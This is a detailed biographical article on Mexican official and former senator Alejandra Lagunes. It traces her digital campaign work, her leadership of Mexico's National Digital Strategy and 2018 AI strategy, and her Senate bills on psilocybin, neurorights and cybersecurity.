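# Alejandra Lagunes: her career in digital government, the Mexican Senate and AI policy

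## From the press office to internet companies and digital campaigns, before 2012

Alejandra Lagunes Soto Ruiz (born 1971) is a Mexican communications specialist and former senator. She worked in advertising sales and commercial strategy for internet companies, coordinated digital campaigns for the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), and from 2012 to 2018 led digital policy in the office of President Enrique Peña Nieto. During those years she was also government co-chair of the Open Government Partnership, an international alliance of governments and civic groups that promotes transparency, according to the Partnership's profile page, *Alejandra Lagunes*.

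Lagunes sat in the Senate for the Ecologist Green Party from 2018 to 2024 and took up artificial intelligence there. The news site Vocero reported on six working groups that she organised with the National Alliance for Artificial Intelligence (ANIA), which she had launched in 2023, to discuss what a Mexican AI law should contain. In May 2025, after her term had ended, the organisers of a telecommunications conference still listed her as a senator speaking for ANIA (M360 Series, *Alejandra Lagunes*, 2025).

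Lagunes has worked on digital policy first from an office close to the president, which could press ministries to act, and later as a senator from a small party, who could mostly only propose. Her career gives a fairly concrete picture of how Mexico makes digital and AI policy, and of how far a plan can get without a law to support it.

### Mexican institutions and parties

In *Política y mercadotecnia en México*, a master's thesis on the 2012 campaigns, Rodríguez Elizalde (2013) calls the presidency the most important public post in Mexico. Mexicans elect a president for six years, and the constitution bars anyone who has held the office from holding it again, so everyone who works for a president knows when the job is likely to end. A unit that one president sets up inside the presidential office can easily disappear under the next.

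Congress has two chambers. In 2012, according to the consultancy report LLYC's *Mexico* (2013), voters chose 500 deputies for the lower one and 128 senators for the upper one. Senators reach their seats in three ways:

- In each of the 31 states and Mexico City, parties put up candidates in pairs, and the pair with the most votes takes two seats. This fills 64 seats.
- The party that comes second in each of those 32 contests gets one seat, which fills another 32.
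- The last 32 seats go to parties in proportion to their share of the national vote. Each party fills its share from a ranked list that it draws up before the election.

A senator elected from a national list represents no particular state. Whether a candidate wins a seat depends on the party's total vote and how high the party has placed the candidate on its list. The lists are an important way into the Senate for a small party with little chance of winning a state outright.

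Three parties matter for Lagunes's career. The PRI, under its present name and two earlier ones, held the presidency from 1929 until 2000, when Vicente Fox of the conservative National Action Party (PAN) won it. In a collection on Mexican political communication edited by Castillo Durán and Esquivel Solís (2020), Edgar Esquivel Solís attributes the defeat partly to the wear of long rule and repeated economic crises. The PRI regained the presidency in 2012 with Peña Nieto. AS/COA's *Mexico Update* (2012) described his first cabinet as a mix of market-minded technocrats and party veterans, some of whom had served in earlier PRI governments.

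The Green Party (PVEM) usually runs in alliance with a larger party. In 2012 it joined the PRI in backing Peña Nieto, in a coalition named Compromiso por México. By the 2024 election it had moved to the coalition led by Morena, with the PRI in the rival bloc, according to *LXVI Legislature of the Mexican Congress*. Morena grew out of the movement around Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who lost to Peña Nieto in 2012, and it has held the presidency since December 2018. Because the Greens and the PRI were allies in 2012, Lagunes's move from a PRI president's staff to a Green seat was a smaller political change than the party names suggest.

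Readers of a Mexican legislator's record also need to distinguish bills from non-binding motions. A bill (*iniciativa*) proposes to create or change a law. It goes to a committee, and it has legal effect only if both chambers pass it and the government publishes it. A constitutional amendment also needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber and the approval of most state legislatures. Many bills never leave committee. The lower chamber's activity report for one member lists 41 bills in a single legislative year (Cámara de Diputados, 2026). The first, from September 2024, proposed adding the feminine word *presidenta* to the constitution and was listed as still awaiting the committee's opinion.

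A non-binding motion (*punto de acuerdo*) is a request for an authority to do something or report on something, usually worded with the verb "exhort". Another deputy's record, published by the Cámara de Diputados (2025), includes one motion to exhort the social security institute for state employees to budget for a specialist hospital in the city of Chihuahua, and another to exhort the agriculture ministry to control cattle imports to keep out a parasite. The chamber dropped both in January 2025. Even if it had approved them, neither agency would have been legally required to comply. A long list of bills and motions therefore shows that a legislator was active, but is weak evidence that the law changed.

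### The press office and the internet companies

Lagunes studied communication sciences from 1990 to 1994 at the Monterrey Institute of Technology and Higher Education (Tecnológico de Monterrey), a private university. She attended its campus in the State of Mexico, which surrounds much of the capital. She later took courses in political communication, political psychology and public image, according to a conference biography in *WTIS 2013* (2013), from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency.

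Her first job after university is the hardest to establish. According to a widely circulated online account of her career, which relies on her LinkedIn profile, she headed the presidential press office until 1999 under Ernesto Zedillo, the PRI president from 1994 to 2000. She turned 23 the month Zedillo took office, so heading his press office would have been a remarkable first job, though a junior post there would have been quite ordinary for a new communications graduate.

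Her official biographies do not support the claim that she ran Zedillo's press office. ECLAC's *Alejandra Lagunes*, published by the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (CEPAL in Spanish) while she was in government, begins its paragraph on her political work with election campaigns. Neither it nor the ITU biography mentions Zedillo. Both are only a few lines long, so the omission proves little. But if she had run a president's press office, she would have had good reason to mention it when introducing herself abroad as a member of another PRI president's staff. She plausibly worked in the press office, but a LinkedIn profile is not enough evidence that she ran it.

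Her private-sector jobs are better supported. ECLAC and the ITU both list Yahoo, MSN, Google and Televisa Interactive Media as her employers and credit her with more than ten years in information and communication technology. The ITU biography adds that she held "leadership positions" at these companies. Such texts usually come from the speaker's own office, so the two are not fully independent sources, but they are at least statements that she made, or let stand, as a public official.

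According to the LinkedIn-based account, Lagunes was a sales manager at Yahoo between 2000 and 2005, and was in charge of strategic planning and premium accounts at MSN, Microsoft's internet portal. Such portals offered free news, email and search, and made their money from advertising. A sales manager sold space on the pages to companies and their advertising agencies, and premium accounts were the largest of those customers. The work involved convincing companies used to buying television spots that a website's audience was worth paying for, then showing them figures on who had seen the advertisement and who had clicked on it.

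According to that account, Lagunes next co-founded Google Mexico in 2008, but the company's office there dates from 2005 at the latest. Jalisco TV carried an interview by the news agency AFP, online by September 2025, with Adriana Noreña, Google's vice-president for Spanish-speaking Latin America, who was visiting Mexico for the office's twentieth anniversary.

The word "co-founder" is odd in any case for the national branch of an American corporation, because the parent company opens and staffs it. People who join such a branch early do sometimes describe themselves as part of its founding team, and she may have meant this, but she would have to have joined well before 2008. ECLAC and the ITU say only that she worked for Google, which is all that can safely be repeated.

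According to the same LinkedIn-based account, she moved in 2009 to Televisa Interactive Media, the internet arm of Mexico's dominant television company, to direct its commercial and digital strategy. The work was broadly similar to what she had done before, but for a broadcaster that wanted to earn money from its audience online. She therefore came to digital government with experience in studying audiences and selling access to them. None of these jobs, as described, involved building software or running public services.

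### The campaigns of 2011 and 2012

That experience was useful to political parties, which were starting to take the internet seriously. Online campaigning in the 2006 presidential election was largely mass email. Esquivel Solís, in the collection already mentioned, cites an estimate by the polling firm Consulta Mitofsky that about 40 million campaign emails were sent in a month, most of them attacking López Obrador. By 2012 online campaigning had moved to Facebook and Twitter, where voters could reply.

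Lagunes coordinated digital strategy for Eruviel Ávila, the PRI candidate who won the 2011 election for governor of the State of Mexico, and then for Peña Nieto, his predecessor as governor, who was running for president. ECLAC mentions both campaigns and the ITU biography mentions Peña Nieto's, but neither describes her daily work. A campaign's digital coordinator at the time would typically have overseen the candidate's website and social media accounts, online advertising, the volunteers who passed on campaign messages, and the monitoring of what people were writing about the candidate.

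Peña Nieto's presidential campaign took an approach that would have been familiar to someone from advertising. Rodríguez Elizalde argues that his coalition started from what voters wanted, much as a company studies its market, and shaped its offer to match, whereas López Obrador's side started from its principles and tried to win people over to them. Peña Nieto won on 1 July 2012, but the result does not prove that the digital work succeeded. Josefina Vázquez Mota's PAN campaign, which Rodríguez Elizalde says followed a similar market logic, came third. The analysis also relies on opinion polls, newspaper coverage and the candidates' advertising spots, which cannot isolate the effect of the online operation.

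The campaign had its worst moments online. On 11 May 2012 Peña Nieto spoke at the Universidad Iberoamericana, a private university in Mexico City. Students questioned him about San Salvador Atenco, a town where a police operation in 2006, when he was governor, had left two people dead and more than two hundred under arrest. They then followed him off campus, shouting "out". PRI politicians said that the protesters were not students and that a rival party had brought them in. Three days later 131 of the protesters posted a video giving their names and holding up their university cards. Supporters declared themselves number 132, and #YoSoy132 ("I am 132") became the name of a national student movement. The monitoring group Observatorio Ciudadanos en Medios counted almost 1.9 million uses of the hashtag on Twitter between the visit and election day.

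The students complained mainly about the media. Salgado Andrade, in *Twitter en la campaña electoral de 2012*, lists unequal treatment of the candidates by private television companies, opaque handling of opinion polls and slanted coverage of the university visit. Rodríguez Elizalde considers the movement the clearest case in that election of an outside event that the campaigns had to respond to. Lagunes was head of digital strategy for the candidate the students were attacking, and she worked on the same networks they were using. Neither of her official biographies mentions what she advised him to do about the protests.

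A second dispute concerned automated accounts. SinEmbargo's *Los peñabots marcaron agenda en México* recalls that Erin Gallagher, who studies social media manipulation, denounced an operation on Twitter in 2012 that gave Peña Nieto artificial support. Mexicans called the accounts "Peñabots". SinEmbargo explains two of the techniques used in this kind of manipulation. Astroturfing, which began in advertising, spreads opinions under false identities so that they seem to come from ordinary people. Political spam accounts support a politician by posting and reposting in bulk.

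Researchers who studied Twitter during the race found inflated support in all four candidates' strategies, not just Peña Nieto's, along with many empty or nearly empty accounts. They called this *acarreo digital*, after the old practice of busing paid or pressured crowds to rallies.

Given Lagunes's position, it is fair to ask what she knew about the Peñabots, but her title alone is not enough to tell. A campaign's headquarters can run bot accounts, but so can a contractor, a local party branch or enthusiasts acting on their own. It would take documents or testimony to show who was behind these accounts and whether she had approved them.

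The third dispute was over Televisa, her former employer. Parts of the press alleged that the company had agreed to promote Peña Nieto's rise to the presidency, which Televisa denied. Rubén González Macías and Martín Echeverría Victoria investigated the broadcaster's possible influence on the election for the volume edited by Castillo Durán and Esquivel Solís, and found no empirical evidence to sustain the allegation. Their finding doesn't rule out an agreement, since a private deal might leave little for researchers to measure. On its own, Lagunes's move from Televisa's internet business to Peña Nieto's digital campaign shows only where a PRI campaign looked for people with digital experience in 2011, though critics could easily cite it in support of the allegation.

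### The transition of 2012

Before taking office, a Mexican president-elect's team prepares the new government's programme and decides who will run the government. In the five months between the election and Peña Nieto's inauguration on 1 December 2012, Lagunes coordinated the e-government part of this work. E-government is the use of the internet to provide public information and services, such as online applications for documents.

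The task differed from her earlier jobs, none of which, as ECLAC and the ITU describe them, had required her to manage public administration. In an advertising or election campaign, one team controls most of what the public sees, and the work ends with a sale or a vote. Online government services must keep working after launch, and they depend on ministries that each keep their own records and procedures.

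According to ECLAC, the transition programme led to a new department in the Office of the President, the Coordination of the National Digital Strategy. Lagunes became its first head.

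## Running the National Digital Strategy, 2012–2018

### What the Coordination could do

The Coordination's powers came from the internal regulation of the Office of the President. Lagunes's team could write the strategy, guide ministries on digital policy, recommend good practice, and monitor and evaluate the results. Ministries and agencies kept control of their own budgets, records and computer systems, so they had to do most of the building.

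According to *Estrategia Digital Nacional*, a performance audit that the federal audit office (Auditoría Superior de la Federación, ASF) completed in January 2019, the government created the unit because nobody had taken charge of the digital agenda of 2006–2012, a problem identified in a study carried out before the strategy.

On 30 August 2013 the government published a Programme for a Close and Modern Government, which required ministries to carry out the strategy's lines of action. But the Coordination could not penalise ministries that fell behind.

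The Coordination also had a weak position in the main forum for coordinating ministries, an interministerial commission on e-government dating from 2005. In September 2013 it asked to use this commission to organise work on the strategy, but nobody amended the commission's founding agreement to give the Coordination authority there. ASF concluded that the Coordination, as a permanent guest, could only comment on members' proposals.

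The Coordination spent only 20.9 million pesos in 2017, about 1.1 million US dollars at that year's exchange rate and 1.4% of the budget programme that paid for it and 13 other units. The programme also funded 515 temporary posts, some with digital duties, but ASF doesn't say how many people worked for Lagunes. With so little money and formal power, she depended heavily on the president's backing.

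### The strategy of November 2013

Peña Nieto and Lagunes launched the strategy on 25 November 2013 at the National Museum of Anthropology in Mexico City. The Government of Mexico's *National Digital Strategy* (2013), the English text, has five objectives:

- **Government transformation:** design public services around the people who use them.
- **Digital economy:** help businesses adopt technology, and encourage electronic commerce and mobile banking.
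- **Quality education:** use technology in teaching, teacher training and school management, and to spread culture.
- **Universal and effective health:** introduce electronic records and remote medicine.
- **Public safety:** use technology to prevent violence and limit the damage from natural disasters.

Five "enablers" supported them: connectivity, digital skills, systems that can exchange data, a suitable legal framework, and open data.

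The fifth objective differs between versions of the strategy. Gobierno de México's *Estrategia Digital Nacional* (2013), a Spanish edition also dated November 2013, lists civic innovation and citizen participation instead of public safety. Press coverage of the launch mentioned public safety, while the government's progress reports for 2017 used civic innovation. The government probably changed the objective after the launch but kept the original date.

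The strategy's main target was for Mexico to reach the OECD average on a digitisation index by 2018 and catch up with Chile, the leader in Latin America. The index combines the price, reliability and use of networks with people's skills. Mexico scored 37.05 points for 2011, which placed it fifth in Latin America and last in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. No unit in the president's office could meet the target alone, because the score also depended on telephone companies, regulators and schools.

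### The single portal, gob.mx

Federal agencies had separate websites, with no common standard for explaining how to obtain a permit or certificate. The government wanted to combine them in one portal, gob.mx, and put about 700 procedures online, according to Telecompaper's *Mexico unveils National Digital Strategy* (2013). An early test version (alpha) appeared in the first half of 2014 and a beta version in 2015.

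Peña Nieto gave the portal a legal basis on 3 February 2015. Under the Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Decreto por el que se establece la Ventanilla Única Nacional* (2015), a procedure moved online roughly as follows:

1. The agency responsible entered the procedure and its requirements in a national catalogue.
2. A subcommittee of the e-government commission considered the agencies' proposals and assessed which procedures could work online.
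3. The agency connected its own system to the portal, following common technical standards, and gradually moved the information from its old website.
4. Once a procedure was fully digital and the systems were connected, officials had to stop asking people for documents that another agency already held.

The fourth step would have made the most difference to the public. An online form saves applicants a trip to one office, but they may still have to collect certificates from several others first. The fourth step was also the hardest technically, because agencies had to open their databases to one another.

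Gobierno de México's *Guía de procesos de tramitación electrónica* gave agencies standard models for common types of procedure and a way to decide which to digitise first. The decree required the portal to start operating within 180 days, by early August 2015. Agencies had to pay for the work from their existing budgets.

The Digital Government Unit of the Ministry of Public Administration (Secretaría de la Función Pública) was responsible for running the gob.mx portal, with the "support" of the Coordination, and dozens of agencies digitised their own procedures. Lagunes can take credit for promoting the portal and making it a presidential priority.

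Progress was slow at first. The government had promised the Open Government Partnership that the portal would offer five procedures in high demand. Gutierrez and Ocejo (2017), in *México Informe de Avance 2013–2015*, their review of Mexico's promises for the Partnership, found only a short survey asking which procedures people wanted, and rated completion as "limited". Their information ends in about mid-2015, before the portal's deadline, so the rating doesn't cover the finished portal. ASF later confirmed that the strategy's digital tools were online and working but did not count how many procedures had moved to gob.mx, so the figure of 700 is a target rather than a measured result.

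### Open data

Open data is government information that anyone can download, process and reuse, such as a spreadsheet of school enrolments rather than a scanned report. A decree of 20 February 2015 set open data rules for federal agencies, which were to publish their data through a common portal, datos.gob.mx.

Gutierrez and Ocejo considered the open data policy substantially complete. The decree, a licence for reusing the data and a publishing tool all existed, and agencies had begun to release files. The advisory council that was supposed to guide the policy had also been formally set up, but Gutierrez and Ocejo could not conclude that it would make decisions effectively.

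The OECD's 2016 *Open Government Data Review of Mexico* praised the country's role in international open data initiatives but found that Mexico had more difficulty making its open data policy matter at home. The OECD advised Mexico to establish the policy firmly in its institutions, find out which data people needed, and work more closely with local governments.

The president's office told auditors that it had issued four recommendations in 2017 based on the OECD's work. They included using the CSV spreadsheet format, avoiding unusual characters in file names and removing decoration from tables. These instructions were useful for preparing files, but ASF pointed out that they didn't address the OECD's broader advice on making the data useful to government, business and society.

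Mexico did well in the Open Data Inventory, an international comparison of how complete and open countries' official statistics are. ASF reports that Mexico ranked first in 2015, ninth in 2016 and sixth in 2017. Much of the credit probably belongs to INEGI, the national statistics institute, which is independent of the president. ASF doesn't give the number of datasets on datos.gob.mx, and a count alone would prove little, since an agency can publish the same information as one file or fifty.

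### The Open Government Partnership

Members of the Partnership write action plans together with civil society groups, and independent researchers review the results. In Mexico, a joint secretariat managed the process. It consisted of the federal executive, the national transparency institute and a core group of civil society organisations known by its Spanish initials, NOSC. Lagunes's Coordination represented the executive during the 2013–2015 plan.

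More than 200 people helped prepare that plan, which had 26 commitments. Gutierrez and Ocejo rated six complete, 13 substantially complete and seven limited. They called the creation of a federal office to monitor progress an important achievement, although the Coordination had no legal power to make agencies comply.

The completed commitments included publishing data on highways, public works and government purchasing. Progress was slower on more sensitive subjects. A system for locating detainees had not completed its first planning phase. Work on the register of missing people stalled partly because officials and civil society groups disagreed about including "forced disappearance", a term that implies state involvement.

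The reviewers did not consider any of the 26 commitments potentially transformative. Ocejo Rojo (2017), in *Informe de fin de término 2013–2015*, found that officials and outside groups cooperated better by the end of the plan. But 65% of the commitments were about publishing information and building digital tools, and she suggested including more on corruption and impunity.

Lagunes also had an international role as government co-chair of the Open Government Partnership, which Mexico led from autumn 2014 until it hosted the global summit in October 2015. The position made her one of the public faces of open government but gave her no additional authority over Mexican ministries. At the summit, Mexican civil society groups complained that their government was promoting openness abroad while changing little at home.

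The cooperation broke down in 2017. On 11 February, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that someone had used Pegasus spyware against three Mexican health researchers and campaigners who supported a tax on sugary drinks. Pegasus can copy data from a phone and use the phone to make recordings. Its Israeli maker, NSO Group, sells it only to governments. Two of the three targets had helped write commitments for Mexico's third action plan.

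NOSC wrote to its partners in the secretariat on 16 February to ask for an explanation and for controls on surveillance. Its ten organisations withdrew on 23 May. They gave two main reasons in NOSC's *Mexican Civil Society Statement for OGP Steering Committee* (2017): their official partners had done nothing about the spyware, and several government offices had tried to weaken commitments in the third plan, which more than 300 people had helped to prepare.

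The letter said there had been no official response in three months. The ministry's later account, *Respuesta Formal de México ante la Carta de Preocupación* (Secretaría de la Función Pública, 2018), mentions an email of 19 May 2017 that condemned unlawful interception and proposed a meeting. NOSC may have overlooked this email, but it came three months after the original letter and only four days before the withdrawal.

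After the groups left, the ministry said it was open to dialogue and encouraged victims to file complaints with the authorities. In a telephone call on 25 May, the minister, Arely Gómez, offered to help them do so. NOSC's *Comunicado del Núcleo de la Sociedad Civil* (2017) replied that it was up to the victims whether to file a complaint, and that the government still hadn't answered the requests made in February.

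The Attorney General's Office opened an investigation, and the special prosecutor for crimes against freedom of expression presented a plan for it in June 2017. A year after the withdrawal, NOSC complained in *Insuficientes resultados del Gobierno mexicano a 1 año de la suspensión* (2018) that the investigation had made no progress. In July 2018 the groups asked the Partnership to intervene formally. According to NOSC's *Carta Abierta de Sociedad Civil mexicana al Comité Directivo de la AGA* (2018), by then they knew of another target, Juan Pardinas, a founding civil society member of the Partnership's steering committee.

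The ministry formally replied that only prosecutors and courts could settle the allegations, and that there was no judicially conclusive evidence. It quoted Citizen Lab's caution that the evidence of government involvement in the first cases was circumstantial, although Citizen Lab had also called that involvement a strong possibility. The ministry was right about the limits of the evidence, but a lack of court findings is a weak defence while the state's own investigation remains unfinished. Nor does it explain why the executive took so long to answer its partners. According to Artículo 19 (2019), one of the organisations that had withdrawn, the two sides resumed preparatory work only in February 2019, under the next government.

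None of this shows that Lagunes's office took part in the surveillance. In its withdrawal letter, NOSC does not accuse the Coordination, and it states that the Ministry of Public Administration held the executive's seat by then. The ministry names three of its own senior officials who handled the dispute. It would still be useful to know whether Lagunes raised the matter with the president, given her earlier role in the Partnership.

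### Rankings and the federal audit

The UN's e-government survey offers the longest outside comparison. Mexico ranked 55th when the government wrote its strategy. ASF collected the later results, with scores between 0 and 1:

| Year | World rank | Overall score | Online services | Telecoms infrastructure | Human capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 63 | 0.5733 | 0.6614 | 0.3139 | 0.7445 |
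| 2016 | 59 | 0.6195 | 0.8478 | 0.3114 | 0.6993 |
| 2018 | 64 | 0.6818 | 0.9236 | 0.4173 | 0.7044 |

Mexico's overall score rose between 2014 and 2018, but other countries were improving too, and its rank was nine places worse in 2018 than at the start. The online services score, which is closest to the work of the Coordination and the Digital Government Unit, rose by about 40% in four years. The infrastructure score remained much lower, and the human capital score, which reflects literacy and schooling, fell slightly. The figures are consistent with gob.mx having improved the government's online presence, but they don't measure how much of the improvement was due to Lagunes. Mexico also fell from 63rd in 2013 to 76th in 2016 in the World Economic Forum's index of how ready countries are to use digital technology.

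It is impossible to assess whether the strategy met its main target, a score of 59.29 on the digitisation index by 2018. Mexico scored 42.55 in 2013, but the president's office did not have the index calculated in any year from 2014 to 2017. It started arranging a study in October 2018 and also planned an agreement with CAF, a Latin American development bank, to measure progress. The agreement was due to be signed on 30 November, the government's last day, but the signing never took place.

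The government nevertheless reported near-complete success. IPAE's *Estrategia Digital Nacional* (2018), a set of slides presented in Peru, puts progress at 94% across 69 lines of action. ASF found the same figure on the government's tracking website, which listed 65 of the 69 as fulfilled. The president's office could not show auditors the criteria it had used to judge a line fulfilled, so the 94% is the government's own assessment of its work.

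The auditors also asked what the Coordination had contributed to 58 digital tools and rules issued between 2014 and 2017. All 58 were published and in operation, but the president's office could document its guidance for only three. For the health service Mi Salud, for example, it supplied a presentation and a summary sheet that didn't show what its staff had done.

The Coordination may have done more than its records show. Much of its work probably took place in meetings and calls, and the president's office sent some of its evidence in January 2019, under a new government, when Lagunes's team may have left. But a unit responsible for guiding and evaluating other agencies should have kept better records of its own work. ASF made 13 recommendations, mostly about written procedures, records and ways to measure results.

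### The 2018 AI strategy

The government presented its AI strategy on 21 March 2018, a little over eight months before it left office. The British Embassy had commissioned a study from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, and C Minds, a Mexican organisation that works on technology policy. The full report, *Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico*, followed in June. It recommended that the government try AI in public services, support research and training, and create an AI ethics council. Its recommendations on data and digital infrastructure included continuing to open government data.

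The report and the strategy are easy to confuse. The consultants wrote a long list of recommendations for Mexico, while the government committed itself to five much more modest actions:

- set up a governance framework, with an AI subcommission inside the e-government commission;
- map how industry and government were using AI and what they needed;
- promote Mexico's role in international discussions of AI;
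- put the consultants' recommendations out for public consultation;
- work with experts and citizens, through the subcommission, so that the effort would continue under the next government.

The officials clearly foresaw that a change of government could threaten the strategy. But the subcommission was a weak safeguard, because it would belong to the same commission in which the Coordination could only comment. No law obliged a new president to keep the strategy.

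On a fairly strict count, Mexico was one of the first ten countries with a national AI strategy, as supporters often say. Canada, Japan, Singapore, China, the United Arab Emirates and Finland had all published plans or launched national programmes by the end of 2017, and France followed Mexico by about a week. Mexico's place in the first ten becomes doubtful if the count includes the American research plan of 2016 and the AI sections of broader industrial or digital strategies, such as Britain's. The ranking also does not reflect what the strategies contained. Canada had assigned 125 million Canadian dollars to its programme, whereas Mexico's five actions were mostly about organising further work.

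Some of that work went ahead in 2018. The government consulted the public on principles and a guide for assessing the impact of AI systems in federal agencies, and in November Mexico joined the group of digitally advanced governments then known as the Digital 9. These steps created no binding rules for AI and no permanent institution to carry the plan forward. Lagunes had left for the Senate by September, before the government's term ended on 30 November. The next administration had no obligation to continue the strategy. She returned to the subject in a Senate motion in 2023.

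## Senator for the Green Party, 2018–2024

Lagunes entered the Senate in September 2018 from the Green Party's national list, and her term ended on 31 August 2024.

The Greens were still allied with the PRI in 2018 and backed its presidential candidate, José Antonio Meade. Parties often use a national list to bring in someone with expertise or connections but no local following.

López Obrador beat Meade, and the Greens soon moved closer to him. By the 2021 midterm elections they were running in coalition with Morena. Lagunes therefore spent much of her term in a party allied with the government that replaced the one she had worked for. Morena lacked a Senate majority of its own, so the Greens' votes gave them some bargaining power, but an individual Green senator still had little control over which bills the committees took up.

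Outside AI, her proposals covered psychedelic mushrooms, animal welfare, brain technology and cybersecurity. None had become law when she left.

### Psilocybin mushrooms and animal shows

Psilocybin is the hallucinogenic compound in magic mushrooms. Mexico's General Health Law puts it in the most restrictive group of psychotropic substances, along with LSD, on the grounds that they have little or no therapeutic value and pose a serious risk to public health. Federal criminal law makes an exception for Indigenous ceremonies, but not for doctors who want to treat depressed patients with psilocybin.

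In January 2023 Lagunes held a forum in the Senate on hallucinogens in traditional and modern medicine, and promised a bill to legalise and regulate them for treating conditions such as depression and anxiety. According to Mexico News Daily's *Senator to present medical hallucinogens legalization bill*, she told the forum it was "scientifically proven" that psilocybin, mescaline from peyote, and the active substances in ayahuasca and the Colorado River toad "are not drugs". She said they had high therapeutic potential and low toxicity and did not cause physical dependence.

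That was too sweeping. Controlled trials of psilocybin for depression have had encouraging results, but there is much less clinical evidence for mescaline or toad secretions. Ayahuasca can also interact dangerously with some antidepressants, which patients with depression may already be taking.

The bill that reached the Senate in autumn 2023 was narrower. *El Partido Verde lleva al Senado la despenalización de los hongos* (El País, 2023) described it as decriminalising psilocybin mushrooms for therapeutic use. It would have reclassified them under health law so that doctors and patients could use them legally.

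Supporters made a medical argument and an argument about justice for the Indigenous peoples who have used the mushrooms for centuries. Natalia Rebollo coordinates a legal defence fund for users of traditional plant medicines. She told ICEERS, an organisation that studies and promotes such medicines, that these Indigenous communities had faced 400 years of persecution, mainly because of the Inquisition. Vocero reported that Earl Blumenauer, then a US congressman from Oregon, also supported Lagunes's effort and praised Mexico for putting public health ahead of punishment.

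The two aims can conflict. If clinics and drug companies gain a legal market, they may profit from Indigenous knowledge without sharing the proceeds, and demand for wild mushrooms may rise. Marijuana Moment, a news site on drug policy, quoted Lagunes as saying that the legislation had to address "how to avoid extractivism and guarantee access". Reclassification alone would not settle who owns the knowledge or who should be paid for it.

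Her proposal to ban spectacles that harm animals was closer to her party's usual campaigns. The Greens had promoted the federal ban on wild animals in circuses, which took effect in 2015. A broader ban would presumably cover bullfights and cockfights, whose defenders cite tradition and jobs. Bullfighting was still legal in most of Mexico when Lagunes left the Senate.

### Neurorights

Lagunes's last two large bills, on neurotechnology and cybersecurity, grew out of a constitutional amendment that she and 16 other senators proposed on 26 September 2023. It would have added cybersecurity, neurorights and AI to article 73, which lists the subjects on which Congress may legislate (MVS Noticias, *Senadores impulsan iniciativa sobre inteligencia artificial, ciberseguridad y 'neuroderechos'*, 2023).

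The signatories came from rival parties and included Eduardo Ramírez, who led Morena's senators, and Xóchitl Gálvez, who would run against Morena for the presidency the next year. Lagunes could evidently find allies across the chamber, but the amendment needed two-thirds majorities to pass, and those are much harder to assemble than signatures. It was still a proposal when she filed the two detailed bills meant to follow it.

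Neurotechnology records or changes the activity of the brain and nerves. Some devices are implants, such as those that treat Parkinson's disease, while others work from outside the skull. Neurorights are proposed legal protections against the misuse of these devices and the data they collect.

Lagunes made her case for a general law on neurorights and neurotechnology in a 200-page bill, *Ley General de Neuroderechos y Neurotecnologías*, dated 17 July 2024. She argued that companies or governments could use brain data to exploit people's biases and provoke emotions or behaviour without their consent, and that existing law did not protect people well enough. She cited Chile's 2021 constitutional amendment protecting people from harmful uses of neurotechnology, and a model law for Latin America approved in 2022.

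The main rules would have been these:

- **Consent:** nobody could examine or alter a person's nervous system with neurotechnology, or process the resulting data, without voluntary, informed and express consent.
- **Brain data:** the law would treat it as sensitive personal data, and people could usually have it deleted. Anyone responsible for the data would have to report a confirmed security breach within 72 hours.
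- **Devices:** the health regulator, COFEPRIS, and a new Commission on Neuroethics and Neurolaw would set certification rules. Nobody could sell, buy or use an uncertified device in Mexico.
- **Work:** employees could withdraw their consent at any time without being penalised.
- **Security and defence:** the bill banned neurotechnology for torture or coercive control, but the new commission could authorise military uses.

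The bill also amended the General Health Law. Patients could refuse treatment with neurotechnology, and establishments using it would need a health permit.

The definition of neurotechnology covered any technology or procedure that directly or indirectly assesses the nervous system or mental activity, whether or not it enters the body. Read literally, that includes hospital brain scanners, sleep trackers and perhaps psychological questionnaires. Combined with compulsory certification, this definition could have made ordinary medical and research equipment illegal until officials approved it.

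The commission seems poorly equipped for so much work. Lagunes described it as a body for consultation and coordination under the president, with a technical council that would meet at least twice a year. Yet it would help certify devices, authorise military uses and supervise police use.

Protection at work also had a large gap, because employers could still use brain data when hiring, promoting or dismissing people, as long as their decisions were fair, transparent and based on objective criteria. A job applicant who needs the money may not feel free to refuse a brain scan, even with a legal right to do so. Banning the use of such data in employment outright would have been simpler and safer.

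Some legal scholars have raised a more basic objection to neurorights in general, that existing rights to privacy, health and freedom of thought may already cover these harms and that adding new rights could weaken the old ones. Lagunes's strongest reply was in the practical provisions, because a general right to privacy doesn't specify when a company must delete brain recordings or how quickly it must report a leak.

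Lagunes said the drafting took 20 sessions and more than 50 hours, with over 20 experts. The document lists 19 participants, seven of them from INAI, the autonomous institute for transparency and data protection. None is listed as working for a maker of neurotechnology. INAI was a natural partner and might have kept arguing for the bill, but a constitutional reform abolished it in December 2024.

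Lagunes also filed the bill at a bad time, with Congress in recess and about six weeks left in her term. She had to submit it to the Permanent Commission, a smaller body of deputies and senators that can receive bills between sessions and send them to committee but cannot pass laws. El Cronista, in an article on a separate AI bill, still described neurorights as a term absent from Mexican legislation.

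### Cybersecurity and digital trust

Four weeks later, with just over two weeks left in the Senate, Lagunes filed her bill for a federal cybersecurity law, *Ley Federal de Ciberseguridad y Confianza Digital* (2024). In a cover letter dated 15 August, the Green senators' chief adviser asked the Permanent Commission to replace the version on the previous day's agenda because the text had changed substantively.

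Since 1999, Mexico's Federal Criminal Code has set a prison sentence of six months to two years for destroying or altering data in a protected system without permission, with longer sentences if the system belongs to the state or a bank. Other rules are spread across laws on data protection, policing and national security. Lagunes argued that these scattered rules left responsibilities unclear and gave too little protection to critical infrastructure, such as energy and telecommunications networks.

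The legal argument was stronger than many of the figures she used to support it. Much of her evidence on fraud dated from 2017 and 2018. She quoted one estimate that cybercrime cost Mexico 5 billion US dollars a year and another, from the security company Norton, that criminals had taken 7.7 billion in 2017. According to a newer figure from the Bank of Mexico, the main incidents that the financial system reported to it in 2023 cost about 88 million pesos, or roughly 5 million dollars. The figures measure different things, so the lower one doesn't disprove the others, but a reader of the bill can't tell from them how large the problem is.

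The bill proposed a national system in which a council of federal officials would set policy, advised by a commission of specialists and civil society representatives. A new institute would do the technical work, coordinate the response to attacks and train people. Lagunes wanted to create the institute by converting INFOTEC, a public research centre, which would save money and keep experienced staff. This was probably the most practical part of the plan. She had seen in government how little a coordinating office can do without its own technical capacity.

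The bill would require organisations running critical infrastructure to report attacks to a national register. It also provided for specialised prosecutors and a common procedure for handling incidents.

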